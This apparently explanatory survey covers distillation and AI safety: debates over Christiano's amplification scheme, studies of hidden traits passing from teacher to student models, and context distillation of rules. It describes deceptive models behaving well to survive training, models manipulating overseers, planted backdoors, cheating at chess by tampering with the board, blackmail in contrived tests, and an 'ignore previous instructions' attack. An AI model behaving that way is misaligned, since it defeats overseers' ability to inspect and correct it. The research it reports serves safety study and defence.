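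Ordinary distillation addresses only the first part of the standard, because its loss is an average over the training examples. Developers can search for inputs that would lead to a catastrophe, but there are far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, as *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Christiano founded. ARC now hopes to estimate from a model's internal workings how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Success would support the claim that catastrophes are acceptably rare, which is slightly weaker than the claim that they never happen.

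### Inspection during training

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares several ways to add inspection to Christiano's scheme. Evan Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Two of the eleven proposals start with a model that learns to imitate a person who can consult that model.

In one of them, the person periodically inspects the model with help from an earlier version of it. They use transparency tools, which show some of what happens inside a network, and search for inputs that make the model misbehave. If they find a serious problem, the developers can fix it or start again. Hubinger credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with calling this second chance a "mulligan", a golf term for replaying a bad shot.

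The other proposal is relaxed adversarial training. The person and the AI assistants estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training lowers this estimate along with the imitation loss. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for specific inputs that make the model fail. The relaxed version also lets the adversary describe a kind of situation without producing an exact input.

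Whether people inspect a model during training or only afterwards matters if the model may try to deceive them. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger describes how a model might learn what its developers are rewarding before training has made it care about that goal, and then behave well just to get through training unchanged. He doubts that transparency tools could reliably expose such a model afterwards, and thinks checks during training are probably necessary to stop deception from developing.

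Training on the inspectors' verdict rewards a model for looking safe to those inspectors, whether or not it is safe. If the developers use the same inspection as the final test, a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that had never been trained on that verdict.

Hubinger suggests that inspectors might instead verify a simpler property that rules out deception. One candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches the overseer's answer, without considering its consequences. It would have no reason to behave well now to gain something later.

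The inspectors could also lose their advantage over the student. They are at least as strong as the team the student imitates, but the student may find a much more efficient way to do the team's work. Hubinger thinks it has to, or training would be too expensive. That method may be harder to understand than the slow discussion it replaces. Even a student weaker than its inspectors might hide its faults successfully, if hiding a fault is easier than finding one.

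### X and only X

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a more basic problem in a 2018 exchange with Christiano, which MIRI published as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Developers can often check that a system does what they want, X, but they would also like to know that it was optimized only for X, with no harmful extras.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run the program and see whether it solves them. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send cellphone signals, which no one could detect by looking at the solved cubes. Developers can use a simple score to train for solved cubes, but they can't write a similar one for the absence of every hidden behaviour.

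The objection casts doubt on two premises. When developers filter the teacher's work, they may keep programs that pass every check but still contain something harmful, so they may not be selecting the behavior they want. When they inspect the student, they again have to recognize harms that nobody has listed, so they may miss some harmful differences. Showing that the student matches its teacher doesn't help, because a perfect copy would reproduce any hidden harms.

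Yudkowsky thinks exactly imitating a trustworthy person would get around the problem, since the copy would have only the original's qualities. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that beats a Go master is easier to build than one whose games experts can't tell from the master's. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore have to be very powerful, and developers would need a reason to trust it before using it to build anything else.

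When a model imitates a trustworthy person imperfectly, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy that differs only in being slightly less intelligent is probably fine, but one that people merely can't distinguish from the person could have any flaw that people can't detect.

Yudkowsky also calculated how hard it would be to find rare corruption in a model by comparing it with real people. Suppose a large team of people sends a quadrillion messages, and for a billion of them, a bad predictor of the team gives a harmful alternative a one-in-a-million chance. The predictor would produce about a thousand harmful messages. But in each of the billion cases, it makes the honest message only a millionth less likely, so comparing one prediction with a real person's message, which takes a day to produce, provides almost no evidence against the predictor.

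A million comparisons reduce the odds that the predictor is honest by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Reducing the odds by a factor of a thousand takes about seven million comparisons, or some 19,000 years of human work. In a distillation run, the same corruption would raise the student's loss at those points by a millionth of a nat, which is too small for anyone to notice.

Christiano replied that, with better mathematics, a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor might be enough. The calculation was for a method that compares many predictors with each other, and he had already become pessimistic about that method for other reasons.

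On the main point, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and that it can't be the solution. He proposed two others:

- **Informed oversight.** A smarter overseer examines the student's decisions with access to its internal processing, for example through a second model that shares some of its weights and produces explanations. The overseer should then be able to tell when a decision serves a harmful purpose.
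- **Worst-case techniques.** The overseer looks for situations in which the student would behave badly, proves that there are none, or understands the student well enough to see why it wouldn't.

With both in place, Christiano argued, an imperfect student could make many mistakes without ever working toward a harmful goal. He thought both problems were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. If someone showed that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

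According to these replies, imitation and ordinary tests cannot rule out hidden extras, so everything depends on inspection by an overseer stronger than the student. The plan is coherent, but in 2018 both techniques were still research goals, so the objection to the inspection premise stood.

The two also disagreed about whether the amplified team would be a trustworthy teacher. Yudkowsky argued that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. People who each carry out one small step of a computation may have no idea what it achieves, so their good intentions can't guide it. He doubted that assistants who each work for one day, starting with no more than arithmetic, could together invent an advanced mathematical method without running a process that none of them understood. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who has won, whatever the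 network predicts, but a team that gives advice has no such outside check.

Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, and that the aim is to combine assistants without introducing those kinds. Whether people can divide hard problems this way is an empirical question, and he wanted to test it on simple tasks. This part of the dispute is about whether the teacher, here the team of assistants, behaves as the developers want. If Yudkowsky is right, a student could copy the team perfectly and still be dangerous.

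Speed was another concern. Yudkowsky could accept a safe method that ran about 20 times slower than its competitors, but not a million times slower. Christiano was stricter, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the plan fail, because developers of less safe AI would get ahead. A student that passes inspection but runs that much slower would fail the usefulness premise.

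### What does it mean to preserve alignment?

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong objected to the phrase "preserve alignment" because an AI is normally aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter serves its users well as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. The same filter might do harm if it gained that influence, even though nothing inside it had changed.

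Armstrong accepts that if a model is aligned when it performs its tasks with the strategies available to it, developers could probably make its successor equally safe on the same tasks with the same strategies.

Amplification is meant to give the next model harder tasks and more options. Developers need that model, A[n+1], to be aligned on those tasks, T[n+1], when it uses those options, P[n+1]. Alignment on the earlier tasks with the earlier options doesn't guarantee this. A model that schedules meetings well might handle a company's finances badly, and a perfect copy of it would do the same.

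Armstrong also describes how the cycle could teach manipulation without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and accepts the first plan that sounds good. Distillation then trains the next model to produce plans that H accepts quickly. After a few rounds, the models may become very good at persuading H. By then H also depends on them for summaries and predictions, including any summary of whether they can be trusted. Telling H to look for signs of manipulation could favor models that hide it well.

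Christiano's answer to such worries, as Zhu presents it, is to preserve corrigibility rather than alignment exactly. Corrigibility roughly means that a model tries to help, keeps people in control, and is very cautious about whether it is succeeding. A corrigible model would ask before acting on an unfamiliar task. Christiano suspects that this attitude is simple enough to learn and tends to correct itself, because a cautious model would try to find its own mistakes. He accepts that this may be wrong, in which case he would be much more pessimistic about the whole plan.

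Armstrong does not seriously object to distillation itself, and considers its success mostly an empirical question. His argument about new tasks challenges the premise that the teacher behaves as the developers want, since behavior that is desirable in one job may not be in another. The manipulation example also casts doubt on the inspection premise whenever inspectors rely on AI assistants. Even a sound certificate would have to name the tasks and powers it covers, and a student approved for writing emails would need a new inspection before being given access to a bank account.

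## Do a teacher's unwanted traits pass to the student?

A student model's outputs often differ from its teacher's, but the student can still pick up traits that nobody meant to copy. If a trait shows in the training data, developers can delete the examples that contain it. In trait transfer, the student acquires a trait from data that doesn't visibly show it, which makes the trait harder to filter out. When the data is unrelated in meaning to the trait, researchers call the effect subliminal learning.

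### Lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, introduced the standard experiment:

1. Take a language model and give one copy a trait, for example with an instruction that says it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue short lists of random-looking numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
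4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask for its favorite animal.

The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favorite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

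Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers. Another student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, even though the filter had kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran their own version with number lists and report in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that 29.55% of a student's valid answers were malicious.

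The original team looked for the hidden signal by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and putting examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait from them. None of these methods reliably revealed the signal.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step toward the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the inputs are.

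A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ measures how far it points in the teacher's direction:

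Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the two outputs differ.

For example, a teacher and student might each compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the teacher's first weight 1 higher than the student's and its second 1 lower. On the input (3, 1), the teacher's output is 2 higher than the student's. The student's gradient step raises both of its weights, the first three times as much as the second. This moves the second weight away from the teacher's, but the student's weights still get closer to the teacher's overall.

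If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the one that links Δ to the teacher's outputs, so the expression is no longer a square. The theorem also covers only a single step, so it doesn't predict how much a student's behavior will change after thousands of steps.

In a test with small digit classifiers, a student learned to recognize digits without seeing any handwritten digits or the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes. By contrast, the student that Hinton and colleagues trained without 3s had seen other digits and the teacher's probabilities for "3".

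### A direction in the activations

The theorem doesn't explain how numbers can carry something as specific as a love of cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the values passing between its layers) to push its behavior in some direction.

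An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a similar way on every prompt, much like a steering vector. The shift changes what the teacher writes about animals and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to predict those numbers learns roughly the same shift, so it also picks up the preference for cats.

To test this, the researchers computed a vector for the teacher, the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction. Fine-tuning on the instructed teacher's lists shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, but fine-tuning on neutral lists hardly did. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

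The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, the ones a steering vector could make the model prefer were mostly the same ones students learned to prefer from numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Neither steering nor subliminal learning ever worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

But one vector can't account for everything that transfers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a text and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. A model steered with the best vector they could find reached 48.8%. The student was sometimes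 right when the count lay outside the range used in training, but the steered model never was.

### How much gets through

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured transfer in much the same way as capability retention. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. A control student learned from the unmodified teacher. Their transfer ratio compares the rise in harmful compliance in the student with the rise in the teacher:

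ratio = (student − control student) / (modified teacher − original teacher)

| Model and change to the teacher | Teacher complies | Student complies | Control student complies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, moderate | 45% | 5% | 2% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B, strong | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate | 59% | 25% | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, strongest | 92% | 60% | 6% | 0.61 |

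The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher was badly compromised, while the Qwen student got steadily worse as its teacher did. Each rate was measured on only 100 harmful requests, and every student was a copy of its teacher's original model.

The effect also depends on the trait and the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original result and extended it to actors and politicians. After training on number lists from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student chose him as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any kind of trait.

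Researchers disagree about which training methods allow transfer. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights without this restriction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained without it on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 3% of the time, while a student trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA named it 87% of the time. Training all the weights did transfer the preference when there was far more data, so a developer who uses this method on a large data set can't assume that the teacher's traits won't transfer.

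A student can pick up traits more serious than a favorite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, but never did so for prompts with men's names. A hidden rule like this is a backdoor, and ordinary tests won't find it unless they happen to include the trigger.

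In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at chess. The model played against a chess program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

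In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, so they received more information than the written numbers contain. In a separate version that used only the written numbers, the French backdoor took 4.5 million lists to transfer instead of 90,000.

### Do number lists work between unrelated models?

Early studies suggested that a developer could avoid subliminal learning by choosing a student from another model family. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to copies of the same model but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that both models probably started from the same checkpoint.

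Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, came to a different conclusion. They found statistically reliable transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data, size or architecture. But the studies differ in what they measured:

| Study | Models | Test | Result between unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen2.5 | How often the student names the animal | No reliable transfer |
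| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B | Whether one model's steering vector helps it predict the other's lists | Little or no help |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 7 to 12 billion parameters | How often the student shows the trait | Much weaker transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Mostly Pythia and OLMo, 0.16 to 1 billion parameters | Rise in the probability of the animal's name | Reliable, usually small |

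Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. They also measured how much higher the probability was in those students than in their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
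| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia with 160 million and with 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

For the last pair, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. The effect is real but far smaller than between copies of one model. A test that counts how often a student names an animal could easily miss a rise of one or two points. Some of the largest effects in Pythia came after very long training that had made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

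The results are mostly compatible. Shared starting weights usually make subliminal learning much stronger, but it can happen without them. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of one model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. This may partly explain the results in small models, since a preference that shows up in how often each number occurs might be easier for an unrelated model to learn than one that depends on the exact sequence. In earlier work on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

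Preferences passed between different models more easily in on-policy distillation, even though the researchers screened the student's text for animal words. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of them the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

This signal was less hidden, however, because the student learns the teacher's probability for "bear" even when the text mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the larger one. Filtering the text alone can't remove the signal, because it is in the probabilities.

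### Ordinary answers

Most distillation trains the student on useful text rather than random numbers. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether correct answers to ordinary science questions can transfer a disposition from one model family to another.

Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of human harm in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. The two scored about equally well on knowledge tests. Each answered thousands of science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

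The students then faced workplace scenarios in which they could either advance their objective or give up some success to avoid harming someone. The table shows how often they avoided the harm:

| Student | Taught by the harm-accepting model | Taught by the harm-avoiding model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

The teachers avoided harm 24.9% and 56.3% of the time, so the students reproduced most of the difference. Granite, an IBM model, is unrelated to the Qwen teachers. Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change.

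Ministral-8B, which number lists had barely affected, also shifted in the expected directions. Ordinary answers may therefore pass on traits in a different way than number lists do. Transfer was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and Granite barely changed with that teacher.

The researchers then tried to remove the signal. At about 2% of the positions in the text, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When the researchers ignored those positions in training, the gap fell to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite. When they had another model rewrite every answer, a difference remained in every combination they tried.

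Safety training after distillation had mixed results. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data backfired, leaving every student avoiding harm less than 8% of the time. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, helped but didn't erase the difference between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original Qwen3-32B. Before this training, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm 16.6 percentage points less often than the original model's. After a general version of it, both Granite students avoided harm much more often, and the difference was 7.0 points. For the Qwen students, the difference fell only from 14.6 to 12.8 points.

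Records of an agent's actions can carry unsafe habits too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher with an unsafe preference carried out safe tasks that gave it no reason to act on that preference. A student trained on records of those tasks still acquired the preference, even though the researchers had removed every record containing suspicious keywords. A keyword filter can miss patterns in how an agent acts, so the experiment is better evidence that this common precaution is weak than that the signal is undetectable.

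### Deleting examples and replacing them

In these experiments, researchers had put the traits into the teacher on purpose. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team studied three unintended traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

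The team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Each run used the same prompts, but the answers came from a different source: Olmo's original data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

The student still doubted the date and engaged in blackmail when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely didn't when trained on Olmo's. Results for the other two sources also tended to follow the model that wrote the answers. The teacher made little difference to expressions of distress, which seemed to depend more on the choice of prompts.

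The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned a date, and for 540, a model played a role. Using Gemini's answers for the date prompts and Olmo's for everything else was enough to produce the doubts about the date. Doing the reverse prevented them. The role-playing prompts had the same effect on blackmail.

Deleting those prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. A model that sees no examples about dates still has to respond to them, and it seems to generalize from the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacing the answers gives the model different examples to follow. The team lists seven possible reasons filtering fails, including mild versions of a trait that the filter misses and a general impression of what kind of assistant would write such answers. The team doubts that subliminal learning is the main cause, because Gemini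 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights.

Blackmail passed to the student more easily than the doubts about the date. Using Gemini's answers for 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1% of the data, made blackmail more common.

An independent researcher repeated the approach with openly available models from different families. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed in nearly every run of a similar test, and the student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The training data was 20,000 prompts with Gemma's answers, 844 of which involved role-playing.

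| Training data | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-playing prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-playing prompts answered by a Qwen model instead | 8.7% |

The 25.8% comes from 450 attempts by three separately trained students, whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%. The replacement answers came from the Qwen model, which blackmailed 2% of the time, so replacing the answers removed most but not all of the transferred trait.

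The second trait was false denial of documented facts about Chinese politics. A Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the facts it was asked about. A small Llama model trained on the teacher's answers denied about 35%, compared with roughly 1% before training. The filter for China-related content had found only 4 examples to remove among 20,000. Adding 660 China-related prompts with honest answers from a different model lowered the Llama model's denial rate to about 5%.

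The researcher also found that a stricter filter hardly helped. After a filter removed 1,011 of the 20,000 examples, a student of an older Gemma model expressed negative emotion at an average intensity of 0.68 out of 10. Removing 1,988 examples lowered this only to 0.63. Deleting answers that mentioned Google or Gemma didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the student behaved like Gemma because it had learned to think it was Gemma.

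Some transfers failed. Gemma's tendency to blackmail didn't pass to a base model from the Qwen family, which blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs. A small Llama model did so in at most 3%, apparently because it couldn't follow the scenario well enough. Its low rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a more capable student would have picked up the trait.

### Finding a hidden signal

Signals are easier to find in some kinds of data than in others. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from neutral ones. It scored an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

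Natural language contains more clues to a hidden trait. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, answers to everyday instructions passed preferences from one model family to another even after filters removed every answer that seemed to hint at them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the hidden topic in such data with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of words as numbers. Feng and colleagues also report that people and language models can often spot the traces by reading the data. Some data that passes one filter therefore still contains traces that a better filter might catch.

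Blocking one route by which traits pass to the student may leave others open. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), researchers gave the number lists of two different teachers the same average size, and transfer didn't change. When they held every number fixed, the choice of teacher still affected the student through the parts of the text that could vary, but in the opposite direction. The tests covered 16 traits and two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

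Other methods examine the student instead of its data. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, introduce a "weight lens" that identified the trait of nearly every student they tested from that student's weights alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues monitor the student's movement along a trait's direction during training and penalize it for moving too far, which cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. But their method works only if developers already know which trait to watch for.

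Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a trait that nobody has named. One teacher writes several data sets on different tasks, and each is used to fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model. A useful skill should change the weights a lot for some tasks and little for others, while a trait present in everything the teacher writes should change them by a similar amount each time. The method estimates the trait's direction by

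û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the covariance matrix of the changes across data sets. If the directions vary independently, multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three data sets change the weights by 10, 2 and 6 in the direction of a skill, and by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 in the direction of a trait. The skill has a larger average (6 versus 1), but dividing by the variance gives about 0.56 for the skill and 200 for the trait.

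Developers can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to write about. In tests on animal preferences with Qwen2.5-7B, the model began mentioning the preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of ability.

However, the formula produces a direction whether or not a trait exists, so Egan and colleagues describe the method as a screening procedure. It can also miss a trait that only some data sets pass on. They argue that such a trait is less of a threat because the student won't show it reliably, but that is not very reassuring if a single rare failure would be catastrophic.

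### What clean training data can certify

Part of the certification argument was that developers could select a teacher's good behavior by filtering its outputs. In Tang and Yen's experiment, two sets of correct, harmless answers produced students that differed by more than 20 points in how often they avoided harming people. A filter that checked only for errors and harmful content would have passed both sets.

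Such an inspection provides no evidence about the trait, because the inspector can't see it in the data. If half of all candidate data sets come from a teacher that accepts harm, and the inspector approves all of them, half of the approved data sets still come from that teacher. Inspection is still useful for finding visible faults, such as examples of cheating.

The problem is especially serious for the Redwood Research proposal to train the original base model on filtered work from a suspect model. The student and teacher would share their starting weights, and subliminal learning is usually strongest when they do. A student from another family would receive less of the model-specific signal, but the experiments with ordinary answers show that changing families isn't enough to keep traits out.

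Researchers don't know how far the worst traits, such as scheming and secret loyalties, would transfer. Dubiński and colleagues studied letter counting, backdoors and cheating at chess as stand-ins, because the real traits are hard to produce and measure reliably. Their students usually acquired only part of the trait, and nobody has shown that a full set of hidden aims can pass through unrelated data. The teachers also weren't trying to pass on their traits, as a scheming model might.

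A certificate would therefore have to record which model wrote each part of the data, since two sets of answers can look equally good but have different effects on the student. The developers would also need to test the student for the teacher's known faults and compare it with a control student trained on the same prompts but with answers from a model they trust more.

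## Can a student be made safer than the model it copies?

A teacher that often behaves badly may behave well under some conditions, such as when its prompt contains written rules or when a task gives it no chance to cheat. If developers train the student only on outputs from those conditions, the student may be safer than the teacher usually is. Developers can also suppress one of the teacher's skills before training the student, so that the student doesn't learn it.

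### Rules that are no longer in the prompt

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation as a substitute for a long prompt. The prompt was 14 conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. It improved a language model's answers, but it took up part of the limited text the model could process at once and added computation to every answer.

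Fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself would have a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't expect its next text to begin with 64. Context distillation trains the model to act as if the prompt were still there. If C is the prompt and X is a passage from a large body of ordinary text, the loss is

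L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ is the original model, given the prompt, and p_θ is the copy being trained without it. This is a form of self-distillation.

The researchers tried this on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Both the prompt and the distillation made the models' text less toxic, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The two methods worked about equally well in the larger models. People who compared the answers preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that the distilled copy was slightly worse.

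Newer versions train the student on its own text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had a student answer without the rules while a teacher that could see them scored each token. One of their tasks was to recognize harmful content such as hate speech. The table shows how often the models classified it correctly:

| Model | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Older context distillation | On-policy version |
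|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

All the students did better without the rules than the original models did with them. The test had only about 500 examples, so the differences between the two kinds of distillation could be due to chance. A model that recognizes hate speech well doesn't necessarily behave well itself.

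Users also find it harder to talk a model out of rules in its weights. In *DUET* (2026), a prompt telling a model not to reveal what it knew about Harry Potter cut its score on 500 questions from 40 to 4.5. When a user told the model to ignore previous instructions, the score rose back to 37.6. After distillation, the same attack no longer worked. The test covered only this one simple attack, by an attacker who could write prompts but not retrain the model.

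In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave students back the instructions or hints that their teachers had seen. Accuracy fell clearly in 8 of 14 set-ups, and some students got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the instructions. If the students had fully absorbed the instructions, reading them again should have changed nothing.

The usual training constrains the student's behavior only when the rules are absent from the prompt, so its behavior when they are present can drift. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the two. In 12 of the 14 set-ups, this reduced how often putting the rules back in the prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Developers who distil a set of rules and then also put them in the prompt should therefore test the model with and without them.

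### Reasoning about the rules

A model can also learn to recall its rules and think about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, including o1, to do this:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests that raise safety issues, with the relevant rules in the prompt, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
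3. Filter the results with a second model that can also see the rules.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that remain.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model that knows the rules scores the answers.

Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. In OpenAI's main illustration, a user sends an encoded message asking for a payment method that police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time both at resisting such tricks and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous.

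OpenAI's models learned from their own reasoning. Other developers often take the reasoning from a stronger model, and the result is less predictable. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, paired seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Learning from small teachers greatly reduced students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its test performance after it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

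The students also kept some unsafe behavior from before distillation. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many students that had failed on a single attempt gave a safe answer more than half the time. On unsafe answers, a student's probabilities and activations were closer to those of the model before distillation. So the researchers had the student write eight answers and chose the one for which its activations differed most from the old model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge by 8% to 11%.

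The similarity is only a correlation, but it suggests that the new reasoning doesn't always replace the old behavior. In many of the cases where the students gave a harmful answer, they still reasoned in the new style, so their written reasoning was no safeguard either.

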